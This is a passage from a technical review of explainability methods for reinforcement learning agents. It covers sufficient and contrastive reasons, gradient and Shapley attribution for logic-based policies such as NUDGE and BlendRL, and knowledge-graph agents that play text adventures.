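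Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, worked out when a person can read a sufficient reason off an unordered rule set. The conditions of the rule that fired are sufficient if no rule with a different outcome can fire on the same input. If, in addition, none of those conditions is redundant, they form a minimal reason. The GetOut example fails the first test because an enemy can be close while the key is to the right.

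Learned rule sets also often contain rules that have different outcomes but can fire together. Siala and colleagues checked classifiers from two rule-learning programs, Orange and Boomer. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different outcomes could fire together in Orange's classifiers, and 99% could in Boomer's, which add up many rules to reach each prediction. These were not reinforcement learning agents, but a policy that merges many weighted rules is built similarly to Boomer's classifiers.

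Decision trees avoid such conflicts because each input follows a single path, but the paths often contain unnecessary conditions. Of 196 classification trees built with scikit-learn, at least 175 had conditions whose removal would not change any prediction, given the tree's other paths. On average, these made up a third of the conditions in those trees.

The answer also depends on which states count as possible. Siala and colleagues let the user supply constraints, for example that an unemployed person can't have a high salary. Suppose that in GetOut a key the agent holds can't also be to its right. "The key is to the right" then implies that the agent doesn't hold it, so the sufficient reason for going right shrinks from three facts to two. Holding the key also stops being a contrastive reason by itself, because the key would then no longer be to the agent's right.

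### The cost of finding reasons

To confirm that a set of facts is sufficient, a program has to check that no change to the other facts would change the action. With 20 other facts, there are about a million combinations. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that no method can find a sufficient reason for every ordered rule list in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is also hard for unordered rule sets. It is easy for decision trees, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can also list all the contrastive reasons for a tree's decision in polynomial time.

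These are worst cases. A common method starts with all the facts and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping a fact only if the action could change without it. This takes one check per fact. A SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make a formula true, can do each check. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this approach on 360 learned lists with 6 to 2,055 rules. On a laptop, they found every sufficient and contrastive reason for every example in the data within the limit of 30 minutes per list.

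Contrastive reasons were short, averaging at most 2.8 conditions on any dataset, while sufficient reasons averaged from 1 to 15.8 conditions. Most decisions had only one sufficient reason but many contrastive ones. Someone who wants a brief explanation is therefore usually better off asking what would have changed the action, although Saulières notes that explanations of this type are under-represented in reinforcement learning.

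*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) looks for properties that make such problems manageable, such as short explanations or a small number of rules. The printed GetOut policy has only five rules, so computation is hardly an obstacle there. Larger scenes are harder because each new object adds facts.

### Reasons for the actions of neural agents

The definitions don't require rules, so researchers have applied them to neural policies. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) explains whole sequences of actions by agents that move around a grid or steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A reason for a sequence is a set of input values, spread over its steps, that forces every action in it. In the paper's toy example, one input can't change between steps, so a reason that includes its value at the first step doesn't need to include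 it at the second.

Using such links made the reasons much shorter. When Bassan and colleagues explained each step of a grid sequence separately, the combined reason had 34 input values on average. Using the links reduced this to 18, and both methods took about a second. A search for the smallest possible reason reduced the average to 7 but took 39 seconds. It finished within the time limit for 99.7% of the grid sequences, though these agents had only eight inputs per step.

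Faster methods test a candidate set on a sample of inputs instead of checking all of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared two such methods with full checks on neural networks and found that at most 25% of their sets were sufficient. Marques-Silva reports similar results for Anchor, one of the two methods, on another type of model, where more than 80% of its explanations were insufficient on four of five datasets. That test included every combination of inputs, even unrealistic ones, and later work that excluded the unrealistic ones found fewer errors.

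In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi (2026) accepts a weaker guarantee for neural policies that plan delivery routes. A set of customers counts as sufficient if, with all other customers blanked out, the policy's choice stays the same in at least 80% of slightly altered versions of the problem. Afifi's program found such a set for 40 of 64 decisions, with an average of five customers out of 50. For the other 24 decisions, it found no sufficient set of up to 25 customers. Most of these decisions were near-ties between the policy's top two choices, so small changes to the problem could easily reverse them.

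Afifi also looked for small changes to the problem that would alter the policy's choice. Without checks, only 19.3% of the altered problems were valid. The rest had errors such as a customer with negative demand or a delivery window that closed before it opened. The program therefore accepts a change only if a constraint solver confirms that the altered problem is feasible.

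## How much each fact counted

Sufficient and contrastive reasons identify the facts that a decision needed, but they don't rank those facts. Delfosse and colleagues call an agent explainable only if it also gives each input a score. Several methods can calculate such scores, and they give different results even for a single rule with three conditions.

### One rule, four kinds of score

Most of these methods start from the gradient for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Ordinary deduction has no useful gradients. If a program counts every valuation of at least 0.5 as true, its conclusion stays the same when an approaching enemy raises the valuation of `closeby` from 0.6 to 0.7. The gradient is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the conclusion switches and the gradient is undefined. Differentiable logic replaces this cutoff with smooth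 arithmetic to train the rule weights, and the same arithmetic gives a gradient for every fact.

Take the GetOut rule for jumping, with made-up valuations of 1.0 for "O1 is the agent", 0.9 for "O2 is an enemy" and 0.5 for "O1 and O2 are close". Multiplication gives the body a value of 0.45 (leaving out the rule weight). The scores in this table come from applying the definitions to these numbers, not from a published experiment:

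| Atom | Valuation | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 is the agent | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| O2 is an enemy | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| O1 and O2 are close | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In a product of truth values, the gradient for one atom is the product of the others, so the least true atom ranks first. This ranking helps identify which fact would have to change to make jumping more attractive. It is a poor measure of which fact supported jumping, because it puts closeness first even though closeness gave the weakest support.

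The second method multiplies each gradient by the atom's valuation. Each of the three atoms then gets 0.45, so the scores add up to 1.35, three times the value they are supposed to explain.

Integrated gradients fix the total by comparing the input with a baseline, which here sets all three atoms to 0. The method moves from the baseline b to the actual valuations v in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in the atom:

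$$\text{IG}_i = (v_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\big(b + t(v-b)\big)\,dt$$

At a fraction t of the way, each gradient in this rule is t² times its final size. The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so each atom gets a third of 0.45.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result fairly among the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in seats. The calculation lets the players join in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result on joining:

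$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[w(C\cup\{i\}) - w(C)\big]$$

F is the set of all players, and w(C) is the result that group C achieves. In the jumping rule, the players are the atoms, and an atom joins by moving from 0 to its actual valuation. The body's value stays at 0 until the last atom joins. Each atom is last in a third of the orders, so it gets 0.15.

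Equal scores are reasonable for a rule like this, since removing any one condition reduces the value from 0.45 to 0. But they add no information beyond the list of conditions.

### The choice of baseline

The zero baseline describes a state in which the agent isn't an agent and the enemy isn't an enemy, which never happens in the game. A more natural baseline is the same scene with the enemy far away, with valuations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then both assign the full 0.45 to closeness and zero to the other two atoms.

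Setting the baseline to 1 for every atom also shows why the rule was not fully satisfied. The body falls short by 0.55, and both methods assign 0.475 of this to closeness, 0.075 to the uncertainty about the enemy and nothing to the first atom. All these scores are correct for the baselines they use, so a score published without its baseline is incomplete.

A plain gradient needs no baseline, but it doesn't reflect whether a fact is true. BlendRL's example rule for surfacing in *Seaquest* when the oxygen is empty has a weight of 0.73 and only one condition, so the gradient for `is_empty` is 0.73 whether the tank is empty or full. Multiplying the gradient by the fact's valuation helps, giving a score of 0.72 for a valuation of 0.98 and about 0.01 for a valuation of 0.02.

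### The arithmetic of "and" and "or"

The scores also depend on how the designers translated logic into arithmetic. In Logic Tensor Networks, a system for training neural networks with logical constraints that Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, extended to sequences and graphs, designers pick from a range of such translations. The three versions of "and" below give the same answers as ordinary logic when every atom is exactly 0 or 1. They differ for the jumping rule:

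| Version of "and" | Value of the body | Gradients, in the order above |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.40 | 1, 1, 1 |

The minimum gives all the credit to closeness, while the Łukasiewicz version gives the atoms equal credit. For two atoms, it adds the valuations, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. *logLTN* (2023) notes that the gradient of the Łukasiewicz version vanishes when the two valuations add up to less than 1. With three atoms, it vanishes when they add up to less than 2. If closeness fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the sum would be 1.95 and no atom would get a score.

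Products have a similar problem when more than one condition fails. If only closeness is 0, it gets a gradient of 0.9 and the other atoms get 0, which correctly identifies the missing condition. If two atoms are 0, every gradient is 0, because each atom's gradient is the product of the others and that product contains a zero. Someone who asks why the agent didn't jump then gets no answer, although two conditions were missing. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) criticises products as a training signal for a related reason. With two atoms, the gradient for each is the valuation of the other, so it is low when both are far from true and the rule most needs to improve.

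"Or" has the opposite weakness. Jiang and Luo combine the conclusions of two rules with the probabilistic sum, a + b − ab, whose gradient with respect to a is 1 − b. When both rules are fully satisfied, a and b are both 1, so both gradients are 0 and provide no explanation for the action, even though it has the strongest possible support.

NUDGE's log-sum-exp avoids this. Its gradient for rule i is

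$$\frac{\partial\,\text{val}}{\partial v_i} = \frac{e^{v_i/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\gamma}}$$

which is a half for each of two equally satisfied rules. The split is sensitive to the smoothing constant γ, however. If the rules have valuations of 1.0 and 0.9, the stronger one gets 73% of the gradient with γ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% with γ = 0.01. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give each of two fully satisfied rules a half, even with the probabilistic sum, because they take into account what each rule would have contributed without the other.

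### NUDGE's scores in GetOut

NUDGE uses plain gradients. Delfosse and colleagues calculate how the valuations of the action atoms, $v_A$, respond to the initial valuations of the facts, $v^{(0)}$:

$$\frac{\partial v_A}{\partial v^{(0)}}$$

In the main example from GetOut, the agent goes right. The facts with large gradients include "the agent does not have the key" and "the key is to the right of the agent", and the researchers turn these two into a sentence explaining the move.

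The sentence is sensible, but it is tidy largely because of the rule. A fact that appears in no rule for going right automatically scores 0. Multiplication also gives every fully true fact in a rule the same gradient. If all four conditions were fully true, "obj1 is the agent" and "obj2 is a key" would score as high as the two facts in the explanation, and a person would have to leave them out as obvious.

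Delfosse and colleagues also calculated gradients for a neural agent in the same state. This agent received object positions and velocities instead of logical facts, and these inputs scored highest:

| Input to the neural agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Key, horizontal position | 1.22 |
| Key, horizontal velocity | 1.21 |
| Enemy, vertical velocity | 1.10 |
| Door, horizontal position | 0.77 |

The researchers object that the key's velocity is irrelevant and that the agent's horizontal position should rank near the top. They conclude that NUDGE produces better explanations.

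That conclusion confuses whether the score describes the network accurately with whether the network relies on sensible inputs. The network may really respond to the key's velocity, in which case the high score is accurate and the flaw is in the network. If the key never moves during the game, training could not have corrected that flaw, and gradient times input would score the velocity at 0. The neural scores also depend on units. Measuring positions in tens of pixels instead of pixels would multiply their gradients by ten and could reorder the list. The values of NUDGE's facts all run from 0 to 1, so their scores are easier to compare with each other, though not with the neural agent's.

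NUDGE's scores cover only part of the computation from the screen to the action. They start from the facts, so a high score for `on_right` doesn't show how the positions of the key and the agent produced its valuation. They also leave out the softmax, where raising one action's value lowers the probability of the others. A close enemy makes going right less likely because it raises the value of jumping, but the gradient of `closeby` for going right is exactly 0 because `closeby` is not a condition for that action.

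The evidence for these scores is three selected states from GetOut, one in the main text and two in the appendix. The appendix contains no deletion test, in which researchers check whether setting a high-scoring fact to 0 changes the action's probability more than setting a low-scoring fact to 0. In the made-up jumping rule, such a test would not support the gradient's ranking, because deleting any of the three atoms has the same effect.

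### BlendRL's merged explanations

BlendRL needs two kinds of explanation because half of its policy is a neural network. Shindo and colleagues score the facts using gradients of the logic policy's action probabilities. For the neural half, they use integrated gradients to map the importance of each pixel. They then merge the two explanations, weighted by β, the neural half's share of control in the current state.

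Using probabilities instead of valuations brings competing actions into the score. In an example from the *Kangaroo* rules, "same floor" has a valuation of 0.9, "on the ladder" 0.3 and a fact about which side of the ladder the player is on 0.8. Multiplication gives 0.27 for going up and 0.72 for going right. Shindo and colleagues stop there, but one can work out the gradients for going right before and after a softmax over these two actions:

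| Fact | Gradient of the valuation | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same floor | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Side of the ladder | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| On the ladder | 0 | -0.21 |

After the softmax, being on the same floor counts only a little more than half as much as the side of the ladder. Before the softmax it appears almost as important, but it also supports going up, which cancels part of its effect. Being on the ladder has no effect on the valuation for going right, yet after the softmax it counts against going right as strongly as the side of the ladder counts for it.

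The merged explanation can still miss an important input. β itself depends on facts such as whether an enemy is close, so the gradient of the blended policy for some input u has three terms:

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial u} = \beta\,\frac{\partial \pi^{\text{neural}}}{\partial u} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{\partial \pi^{\text{logic}}}{\partial u} + \big(\pi^{\text{neural}} - \pi^{\text{logic}}\big)\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial u}$$

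Weighting the two explanations by β accounts for only the first two terms. Suppose the neural half would fire with probability 0.9 and the logic half with probability 0.1. If an approaching shark raises β by 0.05, the probability of firing rises by 0.04, even if neither half's output changes. The shark caused this rise by shifting weight to the neural half, and a merge of the two maps would leave that effect out. A person can partly make up for this by reading the blending rules.

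Shindo and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful, but they support this with example states rather than a deletion test. In their case study, when the logic half was in control, the pixel map was very noisy and didn't highlight important objects. When the neural half took over, the map was more informative but still noisy.

They also had a language model turn the logical explanations into prose. The prompt contained a description of the task, the relevant facts and the agent's action. For *Kangaroo*, the facts were that the player was to the left of a ladder and on the same floor. The resulting text adds that the ladder is crucial for getting to the upper floors, where the joey might be. This purpose is plausible, but it comes from the task description. None of the printed action rules mentions the joey, and a language model that is given the action can write a plausible reason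 for it whether or not the reason is true.

### Decisive coordinates with no gradient

Shindo and colleagues write the logic gradient with respect to z, the list of objects and their properties, but describe the result as scores for facts. The two can give very different answers because a valuation function lies between them. With the function for an empty oxygen tank from earlier (α = 20 and γ = −5), the gradient of the valuation with respect to the oxygen level x has the size

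$$\left|\frac{dv}{dx}\right| = \frac{v(1-v)}{|\gamma|}$$

At a level of 20, this is 0.05. At 0, where the valuation is 0.98 and the rule for surfacing is almost fully satisfied, it is only 0.0035. The sigmoid is saturated there, so close to its maximum that changes in x hardly matter.

The gradient is also 0.0035 at an oxygen level of 40, where the rule has almost no effect. The gradient therefore can't distinguish an empty tank, which is the reason for surfacing, from a level that is no cause for concern. Integrated gradients, measured from a full tank, give the empty tank a score of 0.98 and a level of 40 a score of 0.02.

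Some of the functions that GPT-4o wrote for BlendRL have zero gradient with respect to the coordinate they test. The printed function for `left_of` checks whether the ladder is more than a set distance to the right of the player, then applies the sigmoid to the result, which is 1 or 0. Moving the player slightly changes the output only if it flips that result. The player's horizontal position would therefore get a score of 0, even though it decides whether the rule for going right applies. The fact `left_of` can still have a large gradient, so in this case an explanation is better if it stops at the facts.

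### Facts that carry the same information

All the scores so far treat facts as if they could vary independently, but in a game they often can't. For example, NUDGE's vocabulary for GetOut includes both `have_key` and `not_have_key`, and setting both to 0 describes an impossible state in which the agent neither has the key nor lacks it.

Beechey and colleagues avoid impossible states by changing what it means for an input to be missing. Instead of setting it to 0, they ask what an observer would expect the agent to do without knowing that input. For a set C of known inputs, the result is the average probability of the action over all the states that the agent visits in which those inputs have their present values:

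$$w(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

One example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows only the arrow. If neither the arrow nor the distance is known, the probability of turning right is 0.5, since the car turns right at one of the two junctions. At the first junction, knowing either fact identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1. The two facts therefore share the increase of 0.5 equally, and the distance gets 0.25 even though the car ignores it.

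The alternative, called the marginal approach, fills in each missing input from the overall distribution, regardless of the known inputs. The arrow then gets 0.5 and the distance 0. But the calculation now depends on how the car would react to a sign pointing left at 10 miles, which it never encounters. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach because a policy's output in such a state may be meaningless. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) make the same choice for Atari agents in *ReShap*.

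That objection is weaker for a policy made of rules. A neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training, but a rule multiplies whatever valuations it receives, and a reader can follow the result. The first approach also produces scores that are hard to reconcile with readable rules. If an agent goes right exactly when `not_have_key` is true, and lacks the key half the time, `have_key` gets half of the credit without appearing in any rule. The marginal approach gives it none. The marginal approach therefore seems better for showing which facts the rules used, while the first approach is more suitable for finding which facts would help someone predict the agent.

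Facts that never vary also score 0 under Beechey and colleagues' approach. In every state of GetOut, `obj1` is the agent, so learning this never changes anyone's expectations. The type fact scores 0 even though the rule can't fire without it. Qian and colleagues found an extreme case in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where one of their neural agents always took the same action, so every input's score was negligible.

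Averaging the scores over many states doesn't give an overall ranking either. Beechey and colleagues prove that, over the states the agent visits, every input's average contribution to an action's probability is exactly 0. The scores measure departures from average behavior, so they cancel out. Qian and colleagues average the absolute values instead, which avoids the cancellation but no longer shows whether an input raised or lowered the action's probability.

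### Explaining an action, an outcome or a prediction

Shapley values can explain why the agent acted as it did, what return it earned as a result, or what return someone would predict for it. Beechey and colleagues treat these separately and criticise earlier work for confusing them. In the road-sign example, each step costs 1 and arriving earns 10. The arrow and the distance get identical scores for all three:

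| Junction | Action taken | Expected return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right, 10 miles) | 0.25 | 0 | -0.25 |
| Second (left, 2 miles) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, but this doesn't change the return because turning left leads to the destination by an equally long route. The sign still lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the car is at the start of the trip, with a return of 8 to come instead of the average of 8.5. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Without the sign, the car would turn at random there and earn 4 on average instead of 9, so the arrow and the distance share a difference of 5.

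A fact can count heavily towards an agent's expected return but not at all towards its predicted return. In Tic-Tac-Toe between two perfect players, every game ends in a draw. When the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent has to block, those two marks get the highest scores for expected return, because the agent would lose if it overlooked them. Every square scores 0 for predicted return, because the prediction is always a draw.

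This affects logic agents because many of them have a critic as well as a policy. Scores for the inputs of NUDGE's critic, for example, explain the critic's prediction. Someone who took them as reasons for the agent's next move could be badly wrong, even if the scores were calculated perfectly.

Even scores for the right target are easy to misread. Beechey and colleagues report that in an earlier paper they misinterpreted the scores for two coordinates after accidentally swapping them. Their explanation was based on only some of the combinations of inputs that go into a Shapley value. They also warn that the scores don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning.

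### The cost of exact scores

The number of combinations of inputs doubles with each additional input, and each combination requires an average over states. Beechey and colleagues call a small version of Minesweeper the feasible limit for exact calculation. It has 16 squares and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation requires roughly 11 billion terms if no calculations are reused.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate Shapley values. One network learns how the agent would act with some inputs hidden, and another learns to output the Shapley values for any state directly. They prove that the values are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. In practice the values may be inexact, and anyone who used this method on a logic policy would be explaining readable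 rules with networks that people can't read.

When a single rule multiplies its atoms and the baseline is 0, the scores can be calculated directly, because each of the n atoms gets 1/n of the body's value. Several rules for one action are harder to score because their atoms interact through the "or" that combines the rules. The approach based on visited states has no such shortcut, because its scores depend on both the rules and how often the agent encounters each combination of facts.

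## States stored as knowledge graphs

Many agents that play text adventures record what they learn about the game in a knowledge graph, and a neural network chooses their actions. The facts in the graph are readable, but scores for individual facts are harder to check than they would be if readable rules connected the facts to the action.

In a text adventure, the player types commands such as "open mailbox". The game describes only what is nearby, so the agent needs a memory of other places and of objects it has left behind. The agent also has too many possible commands to try them all. *Zork1*, a treasure hunt from the early 1980s, recognises 697 words, which make about 164 trillion five-word commands. Many agents instead choose from 237 templates, such as "put ... on ...", and fill in up to two blanks, which still leaves about 115 million commands.

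In *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2018) used a knowledge graph for both problems. Their agent built the graph as it explored and used it to rule out some actions. The agent learned faster than the agents they compared it with.

### Graphs from hand-written rules

*Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) extended this approach to 28 games written for human players. Its agent, KG-A2C, updates its graph after every action. A language tool, OpenIE, extracts triples from the description. The program also picks out nouns and adjectives and tests each one by trying to examine it in the game. It links each object that passes this test to the current room, or to a node called "you" if the player is carrying it. If the agent goes down from the kitchen to the cellar,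 the program adds the triple `(kitchen, down, cellar)`.

A neural network turns the graph into a vector (a list of numbers), which the policy receives together with vectors for the text and the score. The graph also serves as a mask: the agent can fill a template's blanks only with objects from the graph, plus a few random words in case it needs something it has not seen. With 20 objects in the graph and no random words, a template with two blanks has 400 completions instead of 485,809.

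KG-A2C matched or beat an earlier template-based agent without a graph on 23 of the 28 games, but the two agents also differed in how they learned, so removing parts of KG-A2C is a better test of the graph's effect. On *Zork1*, a version with no graph also reached about 34 points, only slightly more slowly. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht report that the mask improved scores on 10 games and lowered them on 6, although their table shows 9 and 7. The mask raised the score in *detective* from 141 to 208 but cut it in *deephome* from 29 to 1, perhaps because the graph lacked words that the agent needed. All these agents also learned from a list of valid commands supplied by the game software. Without this list, KG-A2C scored nothing, even with its graph.

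### Graphs from questions about the text

*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of the extraction rules with questions. At each step, the agent, Q\*BERT, uses a language model to answer questions about the description, such as "What am I carrying?", and simple rules turn the answers into triples. The researchers trained the model on about 221,000 questions from other games, taking the correct answers from the games' software.

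They print the graph for the opening of *Zork1*. The player stands in a field west of a white house with a boarded front door, next to a small mailbox:

```
(you, in, west)
(door, in, west)       (door, is, animate)
(mailbox, in, west)    (mailbox, is, animate)
                       (west, is, animate)
```

The agent then goes north and sees boarded windows and a path through some trees. These are the main changes to the graph:

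```
removed:  (you, in, west)
added:    (you, in, north_of_house)
          (north_of_house, north, west)
          (path, in, north_of_house)
          (trees, in, north_of_house)
          (windows, in, north_of_house)
```

The mailbox stays in the graph even though the new description doesn't mention it, so the graph works as a memory.

It also contains obvious errors. Nearly every object is labeled "animate", including the mailbox, and by the third step the graph includes `(west, in, west)`. The training data may be part of the cause, since a printed sample gives "legible, animate" as the correct answer for a sheet of paper.

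Another error occurs when the agent opens a small window behind the house. The only new triple in the graph is `(windows, is, open)`, which refers to the boarded windows on the north side. The agent still climbs into the kitchen, but it may not have needed the graph for this move, because its policy also receives the room description, which mentions the open window.

The language model's answers were exactly right between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the game, and 40% of the time in *Zork1*. Q\*BERT still reached about the same final scores as KG-A2C on seven of nine games, and it learned faster. Ammanabrolu and colleagues see a direct link between the quality of the graph and the agent's performance, but the link looks weak, because the language model answered most accurately on *pentari*, where Q\*BERT scored slightly lower than KG-A2C.

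To encourage exploration, the researchers also gave the agent a bonus for each triple it had never recorded in the graph before. In *Zork1*, a monster called a grue eats anyone who enters the cellar without a light, but the game gives no points for picking up the lamp. An agent with the bonus learned to take the lamp and got past the cellar. Its best score was 41.6, compared with 32 for the same agent without the bonus. The formula as printed gives the same bonus for a false triple as for a true one.

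### How a network reads the graph

KG-A2C processes its triples with a graph attention network, a design that Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced. Each node starts with a vector. In KG-A2C, this is an average of the word vectors for the node's name and for the relations that point to it. The network then replaces each node's vector with a weighted mix of its neighbours' vectors and its own:

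$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

$N_i$ contains node i and its neighbours, W is a learned matrix, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are the softmax of learned scores $s_{ij}$, so a higher score gives node j more weight in the result for node i.

Suppose the field's node has an attention score of 2 for itself, 1 for the door and 0 for the mailbox. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If W turns the three vectors into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the field's new vector before applying σ is about (0.76, 0.33). Repeating the step brings in information from nodes further away. Finally, KG-A2C reduces the whole graph to one vector and passes it to the rest of the network.

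A person can check whether a fact in KG-A2C's graph, such as `(mailbox, in, west)`, is true, but can't read what the network does with the numbers that encode it. The policy can therefore be unreadable even when the state is readable. Unlike NUDGE's rules, the graph doesn't specify which facts support which action.

The attention weights may seem to fill this gap, but they only describe how the network mixes vectors. Later layers could ignore a node with a high weight. The weights are also less flexible than they look, as Brody and Alon (2021) showed in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* The original design computes the score as

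$$s_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1 \cdot W h_i + a_2 \cdot W h_j\big)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are learned vectors. The first term is the same for all neighbours of node i, and LeakyReLU is a function that never changes the order of its inputs. The ranking of the neighbours therefore depends only on the second term, which doesn't involve node i. If the lamp gets more weight than the sword at the node "you", it also gets more weight at every other node linked to both. Brody and Alon removed this restriction by changing the order of the operations.

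### A graph that the agent learns

In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (2020), Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues dropped the hand-written rules altogether. Their agent, GATA, played cooking games in which it had to find a recipe and then collect and prepare the ingredients. TextWorld, a program that generates text games, produced a different map and recipe for each game.

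GATA's graph is a table of 98,010 numbers from −1 to 1, one for each of 10 relations between each pair of 99 entities. Before the agent played for reward, the researchers trained a network to update this table after each observation. In one version, a second network had to reconstruct the game's text from the table. In another, it had to distinguish the true text from text taken from elsewhere. The updating network then stayed fixed while the agent learned to play.

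This training rewards a table for containing useful information, but not for storing it under the right labels. Adhikari and colleagues don't expect the graph to be interpretable, and they note that some of its numbers may encode grammar. They compared GATA with a version that inferred ordinary triples and one that received the true graph from the game's software. The table shows the average improvement over an agent that used only text:

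| Agent's input | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Learned table and text (best version) | 24.2% |
| Inferred triples and text | 14.9% |
| Inferred triples only | -1.2% |
| True graph | 81.6% |

The agent with readable triples did worse than the agent with the unreadable table. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate in the triples, because each triple is either present or absent and a mistake carries over into later steps. An accurate graph would clearly be valuable, but the true graph includes rooms the player has not visited, so part of the 81.6% comes from information the other agents never had.

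### Splitting the graph into parts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds its graph as KG-A2C does but divides it into four sub-graphs. These cover the connections between visited rooms, the objects in the current room, the objects the player carries, and everything with no link to "you". The agent, SHA-KG, first uses the whole graph and the score to weight four pieces of text, such as the room description and the last command. It then uses the result to weight the sub-graphs.

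SHA-KG set a new best score on 8 of 20 games and equalled the best on another 7. It scored 308 in *detective*, where KG-A2C had scored 208, but gained only half a point in *Zork1*. The way of dividing the graph that mattered most varied from game to game.

They also present the weights as an explanation. When the agent entered the command "lower implement" in the game *ztuu* and earned a reward, the sub-graph for objects in the room had the highest weight. This fits the command, but a weight for a whole sub-graph can't identify a particular triple. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) raise this objection in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, which introduces HEX-RL, an agent built to cite individual facts.

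The example is also weak evidence because Xu and colleagues calculated the weights with whichever method they thought was best for interpreting the agent's decisions. Each sub-graph has 50 attention values, and they added up the largest 25 after trying other methods, such as adding up the largest 10 or all 50. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention values explain anything when a network reads text.

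### Facts from outside the game

An agent can also use facts that the game never mentions, such as where people usually keep apples. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, created games that require such knowledge. Their agents looked up relevant facts in ConceptNet during play, and they scored higher and acted more efficiently than agents without these facts. (Kimura and colleagues' rule-learning agent used ConceptNet only to sort words into classes.)

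*Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020) reports that too many commonsense facts overwhelmed the agent. According to *Commonsense Knowledge from Scene Graphs for Textual Environments* (2022), a single piece of common sense may require combining many parts of ConceptNet, so researchers had selected facts from it by hand. The 2022 paper instead took its facts from scene graphs, which record the objects in a picture and how they are related.

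Recent work on graph memory mostly concerns agents built on large language models. *PersonalAI* (2025) prompts a language model to turn ordinary text into triples, replacing both OpenIE and the specially trained question-answering model. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025) distinguishes graphs of the agent's own experiences from graphs of general knowledge. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) surveys how such systems extract, store, retrieve and update facts. A person can inspect the facts these systems retrieve, but a neural network still determines how the agent uses them.

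### Whether agents use the graph

Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, tested whether GATA used any recipe information in its graph. They trained a version on text without recipes or other instructions, so its graph could not record goals, such as an apple that needs cutting. It scored almost the same as the ordinary agent. They conclude that the ordinary agent was not using the goal relations in its graph. However, the ordinary agent opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games, so its graph may rarely have contained the recipe.

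Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, ran a more controlled experiment. The agents played a small version of DoorKey, in which they had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Syed wrote the graph, so its quality was known exactly. Three triples mattered for the task: `(agent, can_pick, key)`, `(key, opens, door)` and `(door, blocks, goal)`. A neural network trained with PPO used the graph in one of three ways:

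- as extra inputs, such as whether the agent is carrying a key, which the network receives only if the graph contains the matching triple;
- as a mask that blocks picking up or opening objects when the graph doesn't support the action;
- as reward shaping, which gives the agent small bonuses for progress that the graph marks as useful.

Syed also shuffled the graph's edges, so that it had the same number of triples but connected the wrong things. The table shows the area under the learning curve, which is higher when agents learn sooner and more reliably, averaged over 30 runs:

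| Use of the graph | Correct graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | |
| Extra inputs | 0.43 | no clear change |
| Reward shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mask | 0.69 | 0.34 |

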